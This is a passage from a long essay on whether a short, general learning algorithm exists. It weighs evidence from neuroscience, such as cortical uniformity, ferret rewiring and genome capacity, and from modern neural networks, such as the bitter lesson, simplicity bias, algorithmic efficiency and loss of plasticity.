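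Minsky and Papert were wrong to extend their judgement about one layer to machines that nobody yet knew how to train. The proposers also extrapolated too far, but they were too optimistic. The Navy expected a conscious machine to follow from one that could tell simple shapes apart. Lenat thought that going from discoveries in mathematics to discovering new rules of thumb would be straightforward, but it took him about six years to get even modest results.

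## Does the brain show that a simple general learning algorithm exists?

The human brain learns languages, algebra and chess, so it is the obvious place to check whether learning can produce the many specialised parts that Minsky and Yudkowsky described. Many researchers treat the brain as an existence proof that some algorithm can learn all this.

### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

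1. People can learn a huge range of tasks, including reading and chess, which did not exist while the human brain evolved.
2. The brain does this through physical processes that a computer could in principle reproduce.
3. Most of these abilities come from learning during a person's life, and few are present at birth.
4. One learning algorithm, or a small number of them, does most of the learning.
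5. That algorithm has a short description.

If all five are true, there is a short, very general learner that needs only the data and energy available to one person. That conclusion would be far more valuable than a limit claim like Legg's.

The first two premises are the least controversial, although humans can do much less than "almost anything". Zador (2019) writes in *A critique of pure learning* that what people call general intelligence "is not general at all", because the term describes a set of tasks that happens to match human abilities. The serious disputes are about how much people learn, how many algorithms they use and how short those algorithms are.

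In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell defends some form of all three disputed premises. He argues that the only innate parts of the mind are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with *evolved modularity*, the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind consists of many innate programs, each for one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. But he warns that practical learners of this kind are "too complex to reduce to a few lines of math". His position therefore supports a learner that is short compared with what it learns but could still be a fairly long program.

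### The similar structure of the cortex

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. People use different regions of it to see, hear, plan and speak, but under a microscope the regions look much alike, with neurons in about six layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these regions perform the same basic operation, and that the signals a region receives make it visual or auditory.

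Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, object that after about forty years there was still no agreement on what this operation is. They suggest that the cortex contains varied building blocks, comparable to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their tentative list includes pattern recognition in sensory regions, short-term storage in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, and the sequencing of movements in motor regions. It also includes *variable binding*, which ties a role such as "subject" to a particular word such as "dog".

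They also point to physical differences between regions. The main excitatory neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps where neurons receive signals, as those in the primary visual areas. The mix of inhibitory neurons also differs sharply. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly under repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex grow stronger, which may help that region hold information.

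Neurons that look the same under a microscope could also differ in important ways. Marcus and colleagues imagine two neurons with the same shape in the same layer. One connects to cells that carry a particular molecule, and the other adjusts its connections according to activity. The two would look identical but follow different rules, just as two memory chips can look identical but hold different programs.

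How much these differences matter depends on what is supposed to be uniform. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone suggests that all regions might run the same computation, share a learning rule, or share only a format for exchanging signals. He considers the shared format the most plausible and the shared computation the least.

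The existence argument needs only a shared learning rule. Backpropagation is a single rule, yet one network trained with it can recognise faces and another can translate. A list of varied computations is therefore compatible with a single learner, and Marblestone conceded that it might be better to ask what kinds of learning rule there are than to ask the question behind his own list. The physical differences could also be different settings of one algorithm, like the network size and learning rate in microgpt. He noted that nobody in 2016 had detailed wiring maps of several cortical regions that could settle the matter.

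The cortex also depends on other structures. The basal ganglia help to choose actions, the thalamus routes signals and the hippocampus is important for memory. Marblestone would still call the number of algorithms small if the brain used 20 or 30, because researchers could hope to understand them all. Understanding them all is a reasonable goal for neuroscience, but the claim that the brain uses 20 or 30 algorithms is much weaker than the claim that it uses one short algorithm.

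### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If regions differ mainly in their input, changing the input should change what a region does. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) tested this in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very undeveloped. Surgeons cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus without touching the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

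When the researchers later showed the ferrets striped patterns, neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded. In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to stripes at a certain angle. Neurons that respond most to the same angle form patches, and patches for all the angles meet at points called pinwheels. The researchers compared these features in rewired and normal cortex by imaging the surface, recording from single cells and injecting a tracer that reveals which cells are connected.

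| Measurement | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response of cells to stripes, in spikes per second | 14.2 | 13.7 | No visual response found |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Patches of connected cells per tracer injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Single cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex. The map was less orderly, with larger, less regular patches. So the input had changed both the cells' responses and their connections, without turning the region into a copy of visual cortex. These results come from few animals. The main imaging comparison used four rewired and three normal ferrets.

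Mriganka Sur's group also tested whether the animals could use these signals. According to Bioprocess Online's *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (2000), they rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to expect a reward on one side after a light and on the other after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side of the brain could see it, the ferrets went to the side where lights were rewarded. Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reports that destroying the visual part of the thalamus made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals much worse at detecting light and no worse at detecting sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

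Pallas (2017), who worked on these experiments, reports in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* that the auditory cortex virtually lost its orderly map of sound frequencies when it gained its new ability. Its cells responded to a broader range of frequencies and needed louder sounds to respond. She suggests that a two-dimensional map of visual space may interfere with a one-dimensional map of pitch.

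### What the rewiring supports

Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data". Makin and Krakauer argue much more narrowly that both regions already had similar circuits for amplifying signals and arranging them in maps, so the auditory cortex could apply its existing operations to a new input. They add that detecting a light does not require the cells' new preference for angles. Telling stripes apart is harder, but it does not show that the ferrets used those preferences either.

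Marcus and colleagues note that the experiments swapped one primary sensory region for another. They knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different region, such as the prefrontal cortex. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that vision and hearing share much of their learning mechanisms, but they provide little evidence about planning or language, which a general learner would also have to acquire.

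Cannell's human evidence has a similar gap. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they do. Other blind people have learned a primitive form of vision from a device that stimulates the tongue. Makin and Krakauer argue that visual cortex may receive weak signals from other senses in everyone, and that blindness may only strengthen them. Increased activity also doesn't show that the region performs a new computation.

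Strokes around the time of birth are a harder test for the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any task. The brain is at its most flexible then, yet most children who have these strokes are left with lasting disabilities. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side, using the matching regions on the right. But Makin and Krakauer note that those regions are also active during language tasks in healthy people, so the regions may have had the right circuits from the start. Cannell could answer that a general learner still needs suitable connections and enough spare tissue. That is plausible, but it means that what the cortex can learn depends heavily on the brain's initial layout.

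Cannell also cites computer experiments in which many different learning algorithms, trained on natural images or sounds, developed features like those in the cortex. He calls this a computational proof that the brain uses one learning algorithm, but it weakens that inference. If many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in two brain regions does not show that both regions use the same algorithm. The experiments do show that algorithms can learn such features from data without a designer specifying each one.

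### How much the genome can specify

The argument that the algorithm is short usually starts from the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair has four possible values, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes.

This covers the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. (Franz's figure of 715 megabytes comes from a similar calculation.)

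Zador compares this capacity with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying the target neuron of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without recording how strong each connection is.

The human genome therefore cannot list every connection in the adult brain. It has to specify rules for growth and learning, and experience has to supply much of the rest. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold such a list. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a complete table of connections among the worm's 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million.

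The genome's 775-megabyte limit on the innate design rules out a vast store of innate knowledge, but it is enormous for a learning algorithm. It could hold more than 75,000 copies of microgpt's code, or a great many specialised programs. Only 1 to 2% of the genome directly encodes proteins, roughly 8 to 16 megabytes, but other parts control when and where cells use those genes. Nobody knows how many bits specify the learning machinery, so the algorithm could take ten kilobytes or a hundred megabytes.

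Cannell argues that evolution favours short designs, since copying extra DNA takes energy and short solutions are easier to find. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. So the energy needed to copy DNA cannot by itself have kept the human genome near its present length, although short solutions may still be easier to find.

The gap between genome and wiring also doesn't prove that most of the wiring comes from learning, because short rules can produce very large structures. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. That grid wouldn't do much, so Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a small set of rules could produce a network with useful skills.

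They used one network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits and another with about 2,000 as its "genome". Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the large network's weights. They alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the improved weights. Each time, the large network started again from the weights the small one generated.

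| Starting weights of the large network | Accuracy before any further training |
|---|---|
| Random | 10% |
| From a genome 1,038 times smaller | 79% |
| From a genome 322 times smaller | 94% |

Full training without a genome reached about 98%. A small genome can therefore pass on considerable skill, which weakens the argument that the brain must learn nearly everything because the genome is small. But the compression here was by a factor of hundreds or low thousands, far below 600,000. The inherited skill was also narrow, as a network that had inherited digit recognition learned to classify clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights.

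### The machinery that reads the genome

Calling the genome a 775-megabyte program also leaves out the computer that runs it. The genome is a program for the molecular machines already in a fertilised egg, which copy DNA and build proteins, and DNA does nothing without them. This matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, as the invariance theorem shows.

For example, a gene specifies the order of a protein's building blocks, and the laws of physics fold the chain into its working shape. To run the genome on an ordinary computer, a programmer would have to write code for this folding and for how cells divide, move and signal to each other, and none of that code is in the genome's 775 megabytes.

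Much of the brain's biological machinery may be unnecessary for a learning program. If the brain's learning rule turns out to be something like backpropagation, programmers can write it directly and ignore the proteins. But then the evidence of simplicity would be the short code for that rule, rather than the size of the genome.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether such a shortcut is likely by comparing two routes to human-level AI. Copying a brain in software requires a good model of brain cells and a scan of how they connect, but no understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. Writing an intelligent program from scratch requires that understanding. People who expect the second route to be much easier seem to assume that the brain as a whole is simpler than its cells, which Hanson doubts.

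His comparison is a good reason not to assume simplicity, but a whole can be simpler than its parts in the relevant sense. A neuron has to feed itself, repair itself and grow from an embryo, none of which a computer program has to do. Pocket calculators do arithmetic with far simpler methods than the brain's. Nobody has established which details of a neuron matter for learning, so we don't know whether learning can also be done with far simpler methods.

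### Skills that animals are born with

The premise that most abilities come from learning is weakest for perception and movement. Zador observes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. A standard image-labelling dataset can have ten million examples, and Zador calculates that a child would have to ask a question every second for about a year to get as many. He concludes that animals learn quickly mainly because they are born with highly structured brains, not because they have a cleverer learning algorithm.

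The comparison with labelled images doesn't rule out a better algorithm, because children also receive vast amounts of unlabelled sights and sounds. The newborn animals are stronger evidence, since they have had almost no time to learn. But Zador acknowledges that humans spend unusually long learning. People must learn the rules of chess, for example, because genes don't contain them.

Innate structure and learning often work together. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, although the map's contents depend on the place. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but have to learn which face belongs to whom. In these cases, evolution has supplied an inductive bias that suits the animal's world. The brain is therefore poor evidence that a learner without such biases could learn from as little data as a child does.

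### A general learner with innate steering

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes takes a position between those of Cannell and Zador. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person.) He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part, which includes the neocortex, builds a predictive model of the world and chooses actions it expects to bring high rewards. The steering part calculates those rewards and does many other jobs. It contains a lot of specific innate content, such as heart rate control and an instinctive reaction to big hairy spiders.

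This division accounts for much of the evidence. The learning part could use similar rules for vision and hearing, as the ferret experiments suggest, while innate circuits provide the fear, hunger and curiosity that direct it. In 2016, Marblestone, who had helped write the critique of cortical uniformity, was developing a related idea. He suggested that one powerful method might do most of the learning and that the brain might generate many different *cost functions*, the measures of error that the method learns to reduce.

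Byrnes thinks the learning part of the brain works by simple, general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again. He expects engineers to design something like it and attach their own rewards, without copying the human ones. This may work for many tasks. But if a child learns to speak partly because innate circuits make voices and faces rewarding, then those circuits select the child's training data. A program without them might need a designer to curate its data instead. Anyone measuring the learner's simplicity would have to count the innate circuits too, or show that a simple reward can replace them.

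### Should evolution's search count as a cost?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design. Zador estimates that evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals, and he describes it as an outer loop of learning around the learning that each animal does. In his view, training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do, so comparing its data with a child's is misleading.

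Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the source code of a learning program and a person's lifetime to one training run, with engineers taking the place of evolution. He notes that people did not build aircraft by breeding flying machines, and that they wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He argues that automatic search is best for programs that are very complicated but need little compute to run, such as a trained image classifier, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple but need a lot. This argument counts directly against Clune's plan to let an outer algorithm discover the learner.

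Whether evolution's search matters depends on the claim. It doesn't matter if the claim is only that a short learning algorithm exists, because the time taken to find an algorithm doesn't affect its length. It does matter if someone claims that a new learner needs as little data as a child, because a child starts with biases inherited from evolution. Anyone who proposes to find the algorithm by automatic search also has to count the computation that search requires.

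The genome limits the information that evolution can pass on to at most 6.2 billion bits, but it doesn't limit the computing evolution could use to find that information. By Achille and Soatto's formula, even 100 useful inherited bits could make a search 2¹⁰⁰ times shorter. A small inheritance may therefore have taken an enormous amount of computing to discover, and people who hope to rediscover it with much less need a better method than evolution's.

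### Hawkins's attempt to build the cortical algorithm

Jeff Hawkins, known for designing handheld computers, set out to build Mountcastle's common algorithm. His book *On Intelligence* (2004) made the ferret experiments widely known among AI researchers, and he co-founded the company Numenta to develop the idea. Marblestone wrote in 2016 that Hawkins was perhaps outside mainstream academia, but that some of his work had been very influential and made testable predictions.

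Numenta's algorithm, *hierarchical temporal memory* (HTM), learns sequences. In its best-known version, each input activates a small fraction of the columns, typically 40 out of 2,048. Each column contains 32 cells that all respond to the same feature of the input, but each cell can represent that feature in a different context.

Suppose the algorithm has to learn the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After "BC" it should predict D in one case and Y in the other, so it has to remember how the sequence began. It does this as follows:

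1. When A appears for the first time, nothing has predicted it, so all the cells in A's columns become active.
2. When B follows, one cell in each of B's columns strengthens its connections from the cells that were active for A. After some repetition, these cells enter a "predictive" state whenever A appears.
3. When B then arrives, the predictive cells fire first and keep the other cells in their columns silent. B after A therefore activates different cells from B after X, although the columns are the same.
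4. The cells for C learn to follow one of these two versions of B, so C also has two versions. One version predicts D and the other predicts Y.

With 40 active columns and 32 cells in each, the same input can be represented in 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways. False alarms are rare. Suppose a cell has 20 connections to a pattern it has learned and enters the predictive state if at least 10 of them are active. If a random 2% of cells are active, the probability of a false alarm is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

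The learning rule is short and local. A cell strengthens connections that helped it make a correct prediction and weakens others, without an error signal passing backwards through the whole network. The network can also learn continuously, from one item at a time. But the rule mostly memorises which patterns follow which, so its success depends heavily on how a designer has encoded the input. What the network learns about one input carries over to a similar input only if their codes share active columns.

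In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins compared HTM with several other methods, including LSTM, a type of *recurrent network*. Recurrent networks feed part of their output back into themselves, which lets them retain information about earlier inputs. One task was to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead from half-hourly counts. HTM was about as accurate as the best LSTM networks. When the researchers altered the later data to simulate a change in travel habits, HTM adapted faster.

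The comparison supports HTM as a method for data streams that keep changing. Part of its advantage may come from the training schedule, since HTM learned from every new count while the LSTM networks retrained at intervals on a batch of recent data. Numenta's researchers also ran the test themselves. More importantly, taxi counts are a single stream of numbers, and an algorithm for the whole cortex should also handle images, speech and planning. HTM never had comparable success with those, and Numenta later shifted much of its effort to making ordinary deep networks run faster.

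### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins meanwhile changed his theory. In the newer version, each small column of cortex learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where it is sensing. A column connected to a fingertip could learn a model of a cup as the finger moves over its rim and handle. Thousands of columns would build their own models and then vote on what the object is, which is why Hawkins calls it the *Thousand Brains* theory.

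Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to turn this theory into open-source software, and the project became an independent non-profit organisation in 2025. Its first system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Monty stores an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, with features such as colour and curvature at each point. To recognise an object, it keeps a list of possible objects and orientations, moves its sensor, and checks which of them predicted what the sensor detects there. Several learning modules can share their results to identify the object sooner.

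In tests published in 2025, Monty learned 77 household objects in a simulator and then recognised both the objects and their orientations. It needed few views of each object, and because it stores a separate model for each one, learning a new object doesn't erase the old ones. Standard neural networks often have trouble learning from few examples and retaining what they learned earlier.

These advantages come from a strong inductive bias. Monty's designers gave it three-dimensional coordinates, the exact position of its sensor and hand-written code for measuring curvature. These suit cups and tools, but they do not obviously help with taxi counts or grammar. Hawkins expects the same mechanism to handle abstract ideas by arranging them in a kind of space, but recognising household objects does not test that.

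Monty also assumes less uniformity than Mountcastle did. Its modules have to exchange messages in a common format that states what they have found, where it is and how it is oriented, but they can use different learning methods internally. This is the shared signal format that Marblestone considered most plausible for the cortex. Such a format would let many specialised learners work together, and the total length of the system would depend on how many of them it needs.

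## What does the success of large neural networks show?

While Hawkins tried to reproduce the brain's algorithm, other researchers trained larger and larger neural networks with a simple method that copies few details of the brain. These networks now have a wider range of abilities than any earlier learning system, so they are the best available test of whether a short algorithm can learn almost anything.

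### The training loop

A language model learns by repeating a few steps:

1. The network reads the start of a passage, such as "The cat sat on the", and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The program measures the error. If the next token is "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 1/8, the error is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.
3. Backpropagation works out how each weight affected the error, and the program changes every weight slightly to reduce it. The probability of "mat" might rise to 1/7, which lowers the error to 2.8 bits.
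4. The program moves on to more text.

In practice, the program averages over many passages before each adjustment. Developers later train the model further with rewards. For example, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and the adjustments make the correct answers more likely.

A single large neural network can translate, write software, answer questions about photographs and hold a conversation. Genewein and colleagues list some of the harder things AI systems had done by 2026. These systems proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids, can break down in finite time. They also rewrote a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

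This success supports some parts of the original claim better than others. Large neural networks have a far wider scope than any learner described so far. Large companies, at least, can afford the computing time, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The data exist for text, code and images, but not for every task. Overall, this success is strong evidence for a working claim about a great many tasks, but no evidence for a limit claim, because Putnam's proof applies to these networks too.

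It is less clear whether the learner is short. The loop fits into microgpt's 200 lines, but the most capable systems also depend on huge collections of human text and years of improvements by large teams.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, made the best-known case for simple methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge.

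In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

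Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program within a single project. But computing becomes much cheaper over a slightly longer period, and programs full of human knowledge are often badly suited to using more of it. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, not their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry.

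His examples favour building in less, but not all of them involve general learners. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, which could play only chess. The vision networks he praises still used convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. A general method needs an inductive bias that suits its data as well as a lot of computing. Universal search, for example, can use any amount of computing and still finds only very short programs.

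### One architecture for many kinds of data

The *transformer*, a network design from 2017, has replaced the separate methods once used for many tasks. It divides its input into tokens and repeatedly updates its representation of each token with information from the others, using learned weights to determine which tokens are relevant. In text, the tokens are pieces of words, and in a picture they can be small squares of the image. Researchers have also trained transformers on proteins, written as strings of letters that stand for amino acids.

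*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a steady merging of methods in machine learning. Specialised algorithms for finding topics in text or outlines in pictures gave way to a few types of neural network, which are now giving way to transformers. Neural network designs can be very short. One vision network that came close to the best results takes only 280 characters of code, although that code relies on the PyTorch library.

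Networks with the same architecture can have different weights. A network trained on proteins can't process English, so the evidence for generality applies to the learning method, while each trained model may still be specialised.

### Mingard's experiment with Boolean functions

A large network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless answers on new cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigates why networks usually find a useful one, using a problem small enough to analyse in detail.

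A Boolean function with seven inputs outputs 0 or 1 in each of 2⁷ = 128 cases, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and estimated its complexity from how much a standard compression method could shorten the string.

They first gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, but it also roughly doubles the number of functions, so the two effects cancel. The network was about as likely to produce *some* simple function as *some* complex one, even though almost all functions are complex.

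The researchers then weakened this preference by drawing the random weights from a wider range. They trained both versions until each answered 64 cases correctly, then tested them on the other 64. For comparison, a third learner picked at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training cases.

| Learner | Simple target function | Very complex target function |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among functions that fit | No better than chance | No better than chance |
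| Network with a weak preference for simplicity | Much worse than with a strong preference | Poor |
| Network with a strong preference for simplicity | Best of the three | Poor |

Even the weak version gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough. Suppose each extra bit of complexity divided a function's probability by 2^0.8 instead of 2. Functions that were 100 bits more complex would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the simpler ones, because there are so many more of them.

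The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the untrained network's probability for each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training cases. The predictions matched the main patterns in the trained networks, which suggests that much of the preference is present before training starts.

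Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs also made more errors when their starting weights came from a wider range, although these problems were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they expect models such as GPT-4 to depend also on biases that arise during training.

### Simplicity in tables, number sequences and untrained networks

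Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in very different data, tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column and trained convolutional vision networks on the pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relationship, but the networks still predicted the labels well. A guarantee based only on the trained networks' compressibility explained most of their accuracy.

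Another test measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it became longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3's preference for simple sequences could have come from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. These untrained networks still produced simple, repetitive sequences of two symbols far more often than complex ones, and training made the preference stronger. The no-free-lunch theorems don't make this bias useless, because real data are also regular.

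### Sterkenburg's objection

Mingard and colleagues see a similarity to Solomonoff's mixture, which also includes every hypothesis and strongly favours simple ones. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that the networks' preference matches real data, but sees little meaning in treating that preference as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Any predictor favours data that are short in *some* code, so the experiments have identified one particular inductive bias. Researchers still have to work out which data suit it.

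Other evidence supports him. A short program can produce the digits of a secure pseudorandom generator, but no practical network can learn to predict them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does a limited amount of computing per input and fails on some simple problems with a recursive structure. In the Boolean experiment, changing one setting turned a good learner into a poor one.

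But a learning algorithm can work without being universal, as long as its bias suits the tasks people want done. Neural networks have learned from tables of airline delays, which shows that their bias can suit data their designers never had in mind. The experiments don't establish what other kinds of data it suits.

### Dependence on human data

Large language models need far more text than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 10 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, so the models were trained on about 100,000 times as many.

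The text's content is a more serious problem for the claim than its quantity. A chemistry textbook summarises centuries of experiments, leaves out the failures and puts the results in a sensible order. A network that answers chemistry questions after reading it has learned what people discovered, but this doesn't show that the same learner could have discovered it from raw measurements. Sutton made a similar point about his own lesson in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models use massive computing but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

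The models have proved theorems that no one had proved before, so human text doesn't strictly limit what they can do. Training with rewards also produces new data whenever a program can check the answers. Genewein and colleagues think that data AI systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage of good text. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn from data it generates itself, without any human examples, but chess has exact rules and each game takes little time, while an experiment in medicine can take years.

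### How fast the algorithms improve

Researchers keep improving their learning algorithms. If one simple algorithm were enough, they could have stopped and just bought more computers. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures these improvements by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same performance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

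capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. In three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This number is very uncertain, because the estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50 depending on which family *k* is taken from. The training recipe also includes the data, so part of the gain may come from better text.

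Other estimates are in the same range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and Genewein and colleagues use a cautious factor of 3. Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. These figures don't measure how much code the improvements required.

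### Which changes made the difference?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace earlier gains to individual changes. A previous estimate had put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The researchers replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes tested, including the replacement of LSTM networks by transformers, gave a combined factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

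Much larger gains came from two changes that help more as the amount of computing grows. One was the transformer itself. An LSTM network needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. Developers who followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues made their networks too large for their data, until DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that network size and the amount of data should grow together.

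| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 levels of computing |
|---|---|
| From LSTM networks to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of weights and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes counted | About 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

These are extrapolations from networks with at most 29 million weights, and the total is well below 22,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a larger total of 6,930, but it also leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for changes that don't depend on scale. But Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the progress to many small changes that add up. The ablations are more direct evidence about the parts they tested, though they cover only changes made by 2023.

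### Is the learner longer or only better chosen?

The two largest gains added little code to the learning algorithm. One came from changing the balance between the number of weights and the amount of data, which only changes a few numbers in the settings. The other came from replacing the LSTM network with the transformer, and a basic version of either takes at most a few hundred lines of code.

The smaller changes add some code, but a learner can work without them. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from their transformer, it needed more computing, but its loss fell at nearly the same rate as they scaled it up. The result gives no sign that the shorter version is less general.

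Choosing a good network design also takes little information. Goldblum and colleagues consider testing 100 million designs on 20,000 examples and keeping the best. Its error on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. Specifying the chosen design takes only about 27 bits, although testing all the designs can take an enormous amount of computing, as with tuned settings. Research teams have in effect been running such a search for a good short learning algorithm for decades.

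Progress up to 2023 therefore seems to have come more from better choices than from longer code. But the products that companies sell also need code for filtering data, checking answers and using tools. If a company had kept a thousand improvements of ten lines each, its learner would have 10,000 lines, slightly more than nanochat. That would still be tiny compared with the weights, but too long to call a simple rule. Outsiders can't check how long the code of the leading systems is, because it is secret.

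The comparison with LSTM networks also shows that shortness alone guarantees little. Both designs are short and learn from the same data with the same kind of loop, yet by 2023 the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much computing.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

Developers usually stop training a model before they release it. The model can still use new facts in its input, but its weights stay the same. A person who changes jobs keeps learning, and a general learner should arguably do so too.

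Simply leaving the loop running can fail. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and several colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network that can only add up weighted inputs. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning, a problem called *loss of plasticity*.

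The researchers kept their networks able to learn by modifying backpropagation so that it regularly gives new random weights to a few of the least useful units. This takes little extra code, so the failure doesn't show that a continual learner has to be complicated. But the networks were far smaller than today's language models.

### Worlds larger than the agent

Sutton and Khurram Javed have given a more general reason to keep learning. Under their *big world hypothesis*, the world is far more complex than any agent can represent, however large the agent is. For example, a robot with room for only one detailed street map does better by redrawing it as it travels than by keeping a blurred map of the whole country.

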